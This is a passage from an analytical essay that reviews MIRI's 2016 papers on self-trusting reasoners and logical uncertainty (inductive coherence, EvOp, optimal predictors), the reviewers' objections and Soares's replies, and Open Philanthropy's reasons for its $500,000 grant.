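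On this view, a reasoner should treat its own past conclusions like the opinions of a wise colleague, as evidence that new information can override. Christiano's example was the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". A reasoner that gives it 49 percent, and then notices this, can change its mind and believe the sentence. The example works only if "I assign" refers to the earlier moment, since otherwise the sentence becomes false once the reasoner believes it. Christiano admitted that it was still unclear how a reasoner learns that a source is trustworthy, but thought that answering that question would require very different techniques.

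Christiano also doubted that an AI system would need to be nearly certain about each of a huge number of changes. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then the new system is good enough at design to make the earlier work obsolete. The relevant number of changes is therefore in the tens. Earlier versions can also monitor later ones at work.

### How well Soares's replies answer them

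Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably won't work very well either. The self-referential arguments behind Gödel's theorem aren't specific to systems based on logic.

There is some evidence for this. The procrastination paradox requires only that a program trust its later self enough, however it reasons. Christiano and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle with a system that used probabilities instead of proofs, but Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the paradox affected it in almost the same form. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. So neither using probabilities nor having limited computing power automatically avoids these problems, though Critch's result still concerns programs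 that write proofs.

But this reply works only if practical systems approximate a reasoner that trusts its own conclusions completely. Christiano's reasoner has more limited trust in itself, and Soares did not show that this would fail. He agreed with the first advisor that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into analogous problems, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, which is a reasonable aim, but Soares had conceded most of the advisor's objection to this paper.

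Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a system smarter than people without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic than the advisors that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI arrives first. Christiano's argument doesn't settle the first question, because it starts with a system that already reasons well and shares our values.

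Soares wrote that MIRI had tried one of the easier ways out, a modular approach, and quickly found that it didn't help. He gave no details, so it is hard to know how much weight this deserves. He accepted that another, a fixed number of generations, would help "in a sense", but said that nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents while simply refusing to pick a big number. MIRI was studying the failure for what it might reveal about reasoning in general.

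That is a fine defense of curiosity but a weak answer to the second advisor, who argued that engineers could avoid the problem without understanding it deeply. If Christiano was right that the important changes number in the tens, a stack of a hundred proof systems would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar's own example has an easy solution if the designers never let the proof checker change. Even a changing checker doesn't always need model polymorphism. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, lets users replace its entire checker if they prove that everything provable with the new one was already provable with the old one.

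Soares's best reply was that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". The project was meant to test the theory by writing it as code, and to encourage researchers in program verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, which he doubted they would do by default. This corrects the second advisor's view of MIRI's aim and gives the paper a more modest purpose that doesn't require AI systems to reason using proofs. But the tools would be useful only if people could prove something important about such systems, and Soares agreed with the first advisor that strong proofs about AI systems were unlikely.

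Recent work gives the modest version some support. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting a language model suggest changes to a running system, along with proofs that the changes are acceptable, while a small trusted program checks the proofs. This is close to the suggester and verifier of 2014, with a heuristic reasoner as the suggester. In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and changes must not alter the results of existing programs. The checker accepts a change that makes the previously meaningless "2 3 4" mean multiplication, and rejects one that would double every numerical result.

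The checking rules can change only with approval from the level above, so Amin's system also has a tower of levels. Its guarantee covers the behavior of an interpreter, which is much easier to specify than the safety of an AI system. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

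## What did the two papers on uncertainty about mathematics prove, and what did reviewers object to?

Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person betting on whether it is a 7 would put the chance at about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the rules of arithmetic determine the digit. If it is a 7, then the claim "the rules of arithmetic hold and the digit isn't a 7" is a contradiction, and contradictions must have probability 0. Anyone certain of the rules must therefore give the 7 a probability of exactly 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning gives a probability of exactly 0.

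One of the technical advisors objected that probability theory doesn't force this; only the extra requirement that probabilities respect logic does. Soares agreed. A person can label two variables "the digit is a 7" and "the digit isn't a 7" and let them vary independently. But then the labels mean nothing, and their probabilities don't help anyone reason about pi. MIRI needed a weaker requirement that a reasoner with limited time could meet.

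MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) named two things such a reasoner should do. First, it should notice logical relationships between claims it can't yet check. For example, a program can't output both an odd number and an even one, so the probabilities that the output is odd and that it is even should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs the program. Second, it should learn from frequencies. After seeing that all ten digits turn up about equally often, it should give the distant 7 a probability of one in ten. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relationships, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with frequencies.

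### Probabilities that settle over time

In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues studied programs that revise their probabilities over time. Such a program, M, takes a whole number n and a sentence f in the formal language of arithmetic, and outputs a fraction M(n, f) between 0 and 1, its probability for f at stage n. Later stages allow more computing time. As n grows, the probabilities should settle on values fully consistent with logic, so that every theorem gets 1 and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

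Abram Demski had proposed programs of this kind in 2012, but requiring only that the probabilities eventually settle is weak, because M could give a sentence any probability until it found a proof and then change it to 1. If the sentence is about the result of a long computation, finding the proof may mean running the computation, which makes an estimate unnecessary.

The stronger requirement, inductive coherence, applies to endless sequences of sentences that some program can write out quickly. "Quickly" means that the program reaches the nth sentence within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Proving the sentences may take vastly longer. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

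1. M(n, "0 = 1") approaches 0 as n grows.
2. M(n, fₙ) approaches some fixed value for every quickly written sequence f₁, f₂, f₃, … in which each sentence provably implies the next.
3. M(n, fₙ) + M(n, gₙ) + M(n, hₙ) approaches 1 for any three quickly written sequences where, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of fₙ, gₙ and hₙ is true.

Most of the result's strength comes from the third condition. Suppose every fₙ is a theorem, and gₙ and hₙ are both "0 = 1". Exactly one of the three is true, and the probability of "0 = 1" approaches 0, so M(n, fₙ) must approach 1. M has to assign this probability to the nth sentence at stage n, when the sentence's shortest proof may be far too long for M to have found. So if a fast program can list true claims about long computations, M must eventually give those claims high probabilities without running the computations.

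The argument extends to any fixed number of sequences. Take ten sequences of statements, one for each possible value of the (10^n)th digit of pi. M's ten probabilities must eventually add up to about 1, but they don't have to be equal. As far as these ten sequences go, M could assign all the probability to 3 every time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged this and used the digit of pi as their own example of what inductive coherence leaves out. One external reviewer nevertheless thought the paper was trying to produce a probability of one in ten for each digit.

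The main theorem is that an inductively coherent program exists. In a forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant credited the proof mainly to Fallenstein. It modifies Demski's program, which borrows Solomonoff's idea of favoring short programs. At stage n, the modified version:

1. draws about 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, runs each string as a program for 2^n steps, and reads the output as a list of sentences
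2. starts with the first n axioms of arithmetic and adds each list in turn, unless a check of proofs up to length 2^n shows that the list contradicts what is already there
3. calculates how often f would end up in the collection over all possible draws, and gives that as the probability of f.

A short program is likely to appear among so many random strings. If a short, fast program lists only theorems, it will almost certainly be drawn at late stages, and by then the check will have removed the lists that contradict it.

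### What a guarantee about the limit allows

An external reviewer pointed out that this program's running time is double-exponential in n, and guessed that any inductively coherent program would be similarly slow. Suppose stage n took 2^(2^n) steps. Stage 5 would take about 4.3 billion steps, or about four seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Stage 6 would take 1.8 × 10^19 steps, or about 585 years. Running the program exactly as written would take even longer, because the number of possible draws at stage n is about 2^(4^n), which is 1.8 × 10^19 at stage 3.

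Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. It was starting with ideals such as Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, and working toward computable methods. He took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean "computable", which he saw as progress. This describes the aim fairly, but the comparison with Solomonoff induction overstates the advance. Demski's approach was already computable, and a computer can also produce a series of approximations that converge to Solomonoff's predictions. The new part of the paper was its condition on the intermediate estimates.

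That condition is still an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that it concerns only the limit and sets no stage by which it must start to hold. If we alter any inductively coherent program so that it gives "0 = 1" a probability of 1 at every stage up to a trillion, it still meets all three conditions, because changing the first trillion terms of a sequence doesn't change its limit. Since no computer would get anywhere near stage a trillion, every answer anyone ever reads about "0 = 1" could be as wrong as possible. The same alteration works for any other sentence.

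The reviewer who raised the running time also asked how someone who needed an answer soon could know whether M(n, f) was close to its final value, and strongly suspected that no program could decide this. The suspicion is correct, because a program that could recognize when an estimate was within 1/4 of its final value could also separate provable sentences, whose final value is 1, from refutable ones, whose final value is 0. It would wait for such an estimate and check whether it was above 1/2. Logicians have long known that no program can separate the two for arithmetic.

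This reviewer also wondered why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The paper partly answers this, because it uses the second condition to help prove that, in an endless list of mutually exclusive sentences, the nth sentence's probability at stage n shrinks to 0. Soares did not reply to two further questions about what the final probabilities mean for sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, and how a user could put in prior beliefs.

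Soares answered the reviewer's closing remark that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". He said MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't fit the established subfields, because some deep problems might be easy for people who approached them in an unusual way. The reviewer was quite enthusiastic about the general area, so the two disagreed mainly about whether MIRI had picked good questions within it.

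The other external reviewer wanted natural examples where the new program gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered one. Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and a method that treats each as an independent gamble gives a probability of 0 to all of them being true, so it can't work out what to expect if the axioms hold. According to Soares, Demski's original method and a simple adaptation of Solomonoff induction both had this fault. The example would have improved the paper, but handling it is still far from estimating the result of a particular computation.

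### Strong reasoning and safe reasoning

Open Philanthropy published one advisor's review of *Inductive Coherence*. The advisor thought the paper was much better written than the average conference submission but doubted that it did much for safety. A system can miss some pattern and still be safe if its probabilities reflect what it doesn't know, while an inductively coherent system can be dangerous if it has to act after a limited amount of thought, because it may be certain of something it hasn't proved. The theorem was about how strong a reasoner eventually becomes, but the advisor expected safety problems to come from subtler faults.

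Soares answered that he wanted simple mathematical models that would fill "the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning", not perfection. That explains the paper's starting point but doesn't answer the objection, because inductive coherence can't be used to distinguish a cautious system from a reckless one at any stage the system will actually reach.

For contrast, the advisor described research on Q-learning, a common way to train a system with rewards. The system estimates how much reward each action will bring, and revises its estimates using the highest estimate among the actions available next. Suppose that ten actions each have a true value of 0, and that chance errors have put each estimate at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest of the ten estimates will be +1 more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the system will be too optimistic about its position.

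Double Q-learning fixes this by keeping two sets of estimates based on different experience. The system picks an action using one set and looks up its value in the other. Errors in the second set didn't influence the choice, so in this example they average out to 0. The advisor gave this as an example of good research on reasoning because it found a systematic fault in a real method, and the fix improved the performance of modern systems.

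Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but thought machine learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they would neglect. The example supports his view, because researchers would want a repair that improves performance whether or not they care about safety. He guessed that the real disagreement was about whether dedicated research could change how people build AI as much as the move from expert systems (programs that follow hand-written rules) to deep learning did, and whether safety required such a change.

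The advisor also expected that studying a real system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, would easily produce stronger results. If AlphaGo rates one position as a certain win, it should give the same rating to any position from which it can move to that one. The advisor was fairly certain that more search and training would bring AlphaGo's estimates into line with this rule, but gave no proof. The review rated the paper somewhere between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual". The advisor could imagine the paper mattering more if AI came to look very different from deep learning, if progress was so fast that any forethought helped, or if computing power became nearly unlimited.

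### Learning when the answers arrive late

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied how to predict the results of large computations after seeing the results of many small ones. For example, a learner might see where a ball ends up in many small physics simulations, and then have to predict where it will end up in a simulation too large to run.

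They treated this as prediction with expert advice, a standard problem in machine learning. On each turn, a learner sees the predictions of several experts, which are other prediction programs, and makes its own. Once the outcome is known, the learner and each expert take a loss, such as the square of the distance between prediction and outcome. A learner that gives 70 percent to something that happens loses 0.3², or 0.09. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best. If average regret per turn shrinks to zero, in the long run the learner does about as well as if it had known from the start which expert to follow.

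Large computations take a long time, so their outcomes arrive late. One external reviewer gave a simple example in which the outcome of turn n arrives after a delay of exp(n) turns (about 2.718 to the power of n). The 13th outcome arrives around turn 442,000 and the 14th around turn 1.2 million, so after a million turns the learner has seen only 13 outcomes and has very little evidence for choosing an expert. The reviewer thought it was trivial that no learner could keep up with the best expert under such delays, though nobody had published the observation before.

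Garrabrant and colleagues used a more elaborate example. A learner predicts one fair coin flip once, the next 10 times, the next 100 times, and so on. It sees each result only after finishing all its predictions for that flip. The best possible expert says 50 percent every time and loses 1/4 per prediction. Two "gamblers" compete with this expert, one always certain of heads and the other of tails.

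If the heads gambler is wrong about all of the first six coins, it has lost 111,111 points and the cautious expert has lost 27,778. The seventh coin has a run of a million predictions. If it lands heads, the heads gambler loses nothing more and the cautious expert's total loss rises to 277,778, which puts the gambler far ahead. If it lands tails, the tails gambler is ahead instead. After every run, one of the two gamblers has beaten the cautious expert by at least 15 percent of the largest possible loss. A learner can avoid large regret here only by guessing nearly every coin correctly.

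Another external reviewer doubted this argument and believed that the cautious expert's expected regret would vanish. Whether it does depends on when the best expert is picked. If we first average each expert's loss over all the ways the coins might land and then pick the best expert, the cautious one wins easily, with a loss of 1/4 per prediction against 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues pick the best expert after the coins have landed, and they are right under that definition of regret. Their example is a problem for common learning methods under either definition, as the reviewers' next question shows.

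### Why not use the standard method?

The reviewer who suggested the exp(n) delay asked why the paper didn't use exponentially weighted averaging, "the simplest algorithm of all". This method averages the experts' predictions, giving each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past losses. For example, an expert's weight might halve with each point of loss.

Soares replied that the coin example was designed to show this method failing. After a seventh run of heads, the heads gambler leads the cautious expert by at least 166,667 points, so the gambler has nearly all the weight. The learner then predicts heads with near certainty throughout a run of ten million, and is wrong half the time. On average it loses about 1/2 per prediction when it could have lost 1/4. A natural repair is to count later predictions for less, so that each run has about equal weight, but Garrabrant and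 colleagues defeated this by letting the kth run have 10^(10^k) predictions. Soares clearly made the stronger case, though the paper would have been easier to follow if it had named the method it was ruling out.

The same reviewer said the paper was wrong to describe earlier work on delayed feedback as limited to bounded delays. Some existing results allowed delays to grow without limit, as long as they grew slowly enough. The reviewer thought *Delay-Tolerant Online Convex Optimization*, by Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2016), might apply directly to weighted averaging. A method in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) also handles unbounded delays for a single learner, by adjusting the learning rate based on the feedback received so far. But its bound gets worse as more outcomes are missing, so it would guarantee little when only 13 in a million had arrived.

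### The EvOp algorithm

The gamblers do well because they can make a million predictions about a single coin. EvOp, MIRI's "eventually optimal predictor", takes away that advantage by comparing experts only on predictions they made after seeing the result of the previous one it counted. In the coin example, it counts at most one prediction per coin. The gamblers then lose an average of 1/2 each time against the cautious expert's 1/4, and no long run can make up the difference. On each turn, EvOp:

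1. takes two experts and finds the first prediction on which they differ by more than a chosen margin, then the next such prediction made after the first result arrived, and so on
2. adds up how much more one expert lost than the other on these predictions, with a small allowance in favor of the expert it is scoring
3. gives each expert the score from its worst comparison over all rivals and margins, plus a penalty for being further down the list of experts
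4. copies the prediction of the expert with the lowest score.

The penalty allows EvOp to choose from an infinite list of experts after checking only finitely many. Experts may also skip some turns, so one might predict only digits of pi.

The main theorem says that if some expert is Bayes-optimal on a subsequence of the turns, the gap between EvOp's loss and that expert's loss on the subsequence shrinks to zero. A Bayes-optimal expert always makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss given everything observed so far, and predicts only things whose outcomes will eventually arrive. No rival can build an unlimited lead over such an expert in fair comparisons, so the Bayes-optimal expert's score stays bounded. Any expert that keeps differing noticeably from the Bayes-optimal one will fall further and further behind.

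The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola. Squared error has this property. A prediction of p for a fair coin has an expected loss of 1/4 + (p − 1/2)², so 50 percent is the single best prediction, and the expected loss grows with the square of the distance from it. If the loss were the distance between prediction and outcome, every prediction from 0 to 1 would have the same expected loss of 1/2. Experts could then disagree forever without the scores showing which was right.

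EvOp's fair comparisons make it slow to learn. With the reviewer's delay of exp(n), two experts who always disagree would be tested on turns 1, 4 and 59, and then not again until around turn 4 × 10^25. After a million turns, EvOp would have used only two of the 13 outcomes it had seen. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a bound on how long EvOp takes to become optimal, but wrote that calling it "weak" was an understatement. The bound is infinite if the task is to predict the output of every possible program, because some programs never finish.

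### Does the theorem cover the digits of pi?

EvOp's theorem applies to outcomes that an environment produces at random, and the digits of pi aren't produced that way. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the random setting because it gives "the right probability" a clear meaning. To extend the result to mathematics, they needed a definition of sequences that look random to any predictor with limited computing power, and they didn't know of a satisfactory one. They had strong reasons to expect EvOp to work on such sequences, but the paper doesn't prove that EvOp ever assigns a probability of one in ten to a distant digit of pi being 7.

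MIRI had announced an algorithm that eventually gives the right probabilities on "every predictable subsequence", in a specific technical sense. The reviewer who proposed weighted averaging questioned whether the theorem showed this. The reviewer argued that if all the predictions concern one type of computation, ordinary methods will eventually have enough data despite the delays. If they concern several types, a learner needs information about which type it is predicting on each turn, and in the paper it gets only the order of events. Soares answered that the learner was supposed to consider all computations and pick out the predictable ones. He said it would also see each program's number, its output and when it finished, and admitted that this was a "weird setup".

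The advisor who reviewed the paper thought the assumption of a Bayes-optimal expert removed most of the difficulty. Predicting long computations from short ones is a case of covariate shift, in which a learner trains on one kind of example and is then tested on another. If some expert is optimal on both kinds, the learner only has to find it, and researchers already knew that the shift does little harm in that case. The hard part is knowing whether an expert that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones. Soares replied that the strong assumptions were part of what made the task possible at all. That is probably true, but it also confirms that the theorem doesn't address the hard part.

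This advisor was still more sympathetic to the subject than to the paper, partly because discussion with the other reviewers had turned up a use for logical uncertainty. Designers could let a system consider a huge range of hypotheses, such as all programs up to some length, in the hope that the truth is among them. The remaining errors would come largely from the system's shortcuts in searching that range, and a theory of logical uncertainty might help it estimate how large those errors are. The advisor preferred to assume that the hypotheses will be wrong somehow and to build systems that tolerate this, but thought it worthwhile for someone to explore the other approach.

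Soares gave a broader reason for studying logical uncertainty, arguing that the whole problem of AI is in a sense one of logical uncertainty. To choose an action, an agent has to find one that scores highly on a function measuring how good the world will be after each action, and it can't compute that function exactly. This argument suggests that logical uncertainty is important, but it doesn't make EvOp a better answer to the problem.

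### A gap in the proof and estimates of difficulty

The reviewer who asked about weighted averaging found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, which the main theorem depends on. The lemma says that an optimal expert's score stays bounded, and the proof treats the scores as a random walk that drifts in that expert's favor. The reviewer had three complaints:

- The proof used quantities that depend on the total number of tests, which might give away information about outcomes still to come.
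- It took an inequality that holds for a fixed number of tests and applied it when the number was itself random.
- It assumed without proof that the quantities form a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the past only through the step before it.

The reviewer, an expert in the field, could not verify the proof MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy, but suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares, who had told Open Philanthropy that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, wrote clarifications showing that the quantities depend only on earlier observations and do form a Markov chain. The revised paper keeps the theorem, and its proof also bounds the probability separately for each possible number of tests and adds up the results, much as the reviewer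 had suggested.

This reviewer thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive them in "a day or two". That estimate is questionable because the reviewer described the main result as an algorithm that finishes in finite time, while the theorem says that EvOp's predictions converge on optimal ones. Even so, Soares called this second review quite good, said he agreed with nearly all of it, and accepted that the algorithm was easy to come up with. He didn't respond to the first reviewer's estimate of a couple of weeks, but when answering that reviewer's doubts about the theorem's meaning, he said the result was less trivial than the reviewer had recognized.

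The reviewer who found the gaps also saw something "self-defeating" in the exercise, because the problem exists only for reasoners with limited computing power, yet EvOp can use unlimited computing power and consult infinitely many experts. The theorem would still hold with a short list of fast experts, but even the best of them would probably predict very large computations badly. MIRI's general defense, that one should first learn what to do with unlimited computing power, is weaker here than it was for the diamond-making computer, because an unlimited computer could just run the computations. The problem makes sense only if the learner must predict before it sees the answer. EvOp's delays ensure this, but they don't limit how much it can compute in the meantime.

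Soares had conceded that neither paper was compelling alone, and he didn't find either algorithm particularly interesting in itself. Each algorithm lacks a property that the other has. *Inductive Coherence* gives no reason to expect a probability of one in ten for the distant 7. EvOp may copy different experts for the claims "this program will output 1" and "this program won't output 1", so it gives no reason to expect the two probabilities to add up to 1. *Logical Induction* (2016) later presented a single method with both properties.

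### Kosoy's optimal predictors

*Optimal Predictors*, the unfinished draft, got what Open Philanthropy called "very mixed reviews". Soares had expected many reviewers to give up on it, because he thought its mathematics was impressive but its prose was worse than that of the other papers. A fuller version by Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a friend who bets, at ten to one, that the number 7614829 on a license plate isn't prime. About one number in 16 of that size is prime. Seeing that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the chance to roughly 22 percent by Kosoy's rounded arithmetic, so the bet is worth taking. (The friend wins, since the number is 271 × 28,099.)

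Kosoy defines "the right probability", which EvOp's theorem left undefined. An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably lower average squared error on the same kind of question. Under certain conditions such estimators are well calibrated, so about 22 percent of the numbers they give a 22 percent chance of being prime really are prime. Kosoy also proved that optimal estimators exist for a broad class of problems in which a program can efficiently generate practice questions with roughly correct answers. The construction tries every short program on the practice questions and keeps the one with the smallest error. MIRI announced the paper as a new framework for logical uncertainty in December 2016, after Open Philanthropy had made its grant.

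## What did Open Philanthropy conclude in 2016, and how much should the reviews count?

When Open Philanthropy announced its $500,000 grant in September 2016, its main conclusions about the Agent Foundations agenda were that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on it and that it had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. These were mainly the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, who called the conclusion about potential "particularly tentative" and were not confident that they fully understood the research. Some technical advisors thought that versions of the agenda could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively.

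The advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. The agenda might still matter if such AI took longer or came from other methods, though deep learning has dominated the field since.

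Reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* as the notable exception. Open Philanthropy also asked the advisors how much work the papers represented altogether, and summarized their discussion by comparing the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

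This comparison covers only the reviewed work, which MIRI had chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Such a sample can't establish what donors got for the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015. The comparison also leaves out how widely the external reviewers' estimates varied, from a day or two of a graduate student's time for *Asymptotic Convergence* to a project that only about 20 people could start for the HOL paper.

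### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year. Its doubts about the research were the main reason it rejected the top figure, which it would probably have promised for two years. MIRI then had a budget of about $2 million a year and at least $2.4 million in reserve, so it was not about to close.

The main argument for making a grant was that Open Philanthropy might be wrong about the research. MIRI had worked on the problem for years while few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. If the research was better than it looked, ordinary funders were unlikely to make up for the mistake. The research might also improve. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, on safe systems developed from existing machine learning methods. Open Philanthropy had not reviewed it thoroughly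 because there was so little to review, and it wondered whether MIRI would have any special advantage there.

Its other reasons had less to do with the quality of the papers:

- MIRI would add to the number of researchers thinking carefully about AI safety, generally without drawing them away from the top AI labs. Its unusual pessimism might also help it see how standard approaches could go wrong.
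- MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI system the right values since at least 2001. The advisors and the staff who decided on the grant generally agreed that it deserved some support for this.
- It had helped other useful projects get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which Open Philanthropy also funded.
- Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. GiveWell sometimes paid charities for taking part in its evaluations, and MIRI had put in several times the usual effort.

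Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject. It worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from one recent hire, very little practical experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. It expected to give similar amounts to some of the stronger academics in the field, though it said that MIRI's research alone was worth less than theirs. The grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought well of highly reliable agent design, because most of the reasons for the grant would have applied even if the five results had been worthless.

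Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, because it thought most of its open questions would take longer to answer. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, when renewal would probably require a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case that the theoretical research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new benefit of another kind. One of these might be enough, so MIRI could have kept its funding without persuading Open Philanthropy of the case for HRAD.

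### What Soares predicted

Before the papers went to external reviewers, Soares gave Beckstead his probabilities that a reviewer would find each one bad, "meh" or good. He warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, both lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two, both negative |
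| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Two, unpublished; "very mixed" with the advisors' reviews included |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One, very favorable |

He expected a lukewarm reception and mostly got one. He thought reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* would find it correct and fairly well written but wonder what problem it was solving, which is close to what happened. He also expected reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from the study of online learning, and they did.

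Soares did worse at predicting which papers would do well. He expected most reviewers not to understand the HOL paper, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel. Its one external reviewer understood it very well and wrote the most favorable of the published external reviews. Soares was probably picturing a typical computer scientist, but Open Philanthropy had found a specialist, with some difficulty.

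The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts like these by squaring the gap between forecast and result for each possible grade and adding up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If we count both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* as "meh", both reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* as bad, and the HOL review as good, Soares averages 0.66 over the five reviews. Always giving each grade a one-in-three chance would average 0.67. If we count the *Asymptotic Convergence* reviews as "meh" instead, his average improves to 0.48. Five reviews are too few to tell us much about his judgment, but these scores aren't evidence of great foresight.

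Soares also told Beckstead that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, so he did not foresee the gaps in the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof.

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and said their content mostly matched Soares's low-confidence predictions. This fairly describes the general tone, but it leaves out the two most informative surprises, the HOL paper's success and the gaps in the proof.

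### Would better work have got better reviews?

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to find the work impressive without far more discussion than they had time for. MIRI thought this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the disappointing reviews are weak evidence that it hadn't.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how weak the reviews are as evidence. Suppose we start with even odds that MIRI had made substantial progress, and that reviewers had an 80 percent chance of finding the work unimpressive if it had and a 90 percent chance if it hadn't. In 200 imaginary cases, 100 with progress and 100 without, reviewers would be unimpressed by 80 in the first group and 90 in the second. A poor reception would therefore lower the chance that MIRI had made progress from 50 percent to 80 out of 170, or 47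 percent. If real progress had only a 50 percent chance of a poor reception, the chance would fall to 50 out of 140, or 36 percent.

These numbers are only illustrations, but Soares's forecasts give some idea of what MIRI thought the real ones were. Because he believed that MIRI had made progress, he was more or less forecasting how reviewers would react to progress. He gave *Inductive Coherence* an 80 percent chance of a bad or "meh" external review. He was more hopeful about how the technical advisors would judge a paper's progress by MIRI's own standards, putting the chance of a bad or "meh" answer at 55 percent for *Inductive Coherence* and 50 percent for the HOL paper. So even on MIRI's view, disappointment from an advisor should have counted for a good deal more than disappointment from a professor.

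Both advisors who reviewed the HOL paper saw progress on the problem it addressed. According to the published reviews, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* made little progress on theirs, though the advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

MIRI's warning also makes a favorable review stronger evidence, so anyone who discounts the bad reviews for MIRI's reason should take the good one quite seriously. If good work impresses a reviewer 20 percent of the time and poor work 10 percent of the time, one good review doubles the odds that the work is good. If the odds started even, the favorable external review would raise the chance that the HOL paper was real progress to 67 percent.

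Several poor reviews are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as they would be if they were independent. Using the figures of 80 and 90 percent, four independent poor reviews would lower the probability from 50 to 38 percent. These reviews probably weren't independent, because a reader who lacked the background to see the purpose of *Inductive Coherence* would have found *Asymptotic Convergence* pointless for the same reason.

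Yudkowsky had made a stronger argument in an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the reviews. Soares later published part of the email. Yudkowsky expected techniques that people could use in a safe AI to have very simple cores. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would see one and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's solutions looked hard, he said, MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject.

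Yudkowsky's argument has some merit, since many good ideas look obvious once somebody has stated them. But many results look easy because they contain little of substance, and an outsider can't use his argument to tell the difference. It would also take away most of the credit for the HOL paper, which looked hardest.

The reasons in a review matter more than whether it was for or against, which is all the discussion so far has considered. A reviewer doesn't need to know why MIRI cares about a theorem to find a hole in its proof, but one who sees no point in the problem may just be missing that context. Soares conceded many of the criticisms, but MIRI still thought *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were important steps toward logical induction. MIRI suggested that either its explanations were weak or the importance of the results was hard to see from the papers alone.

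MIRI's warning applies least to Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, had many conversations with its staff, and spent about 100 hours on the agenda. He remained unconvinced, which Soares later said had surprised him. Soares took much of the blame. He said he had tried to answer questions about which specific disaster each piece of research would prevent, when MIRI mostly didn't choose its research that way. He also hadn't checked whether Dewey understood him until Dewey wrote up what he had learned so far, which revealed many misunderstandings. His explanation is believable, but it also means the case for the agenda was very hard to explain, even to a sympathetic expert.

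### The argument among donors

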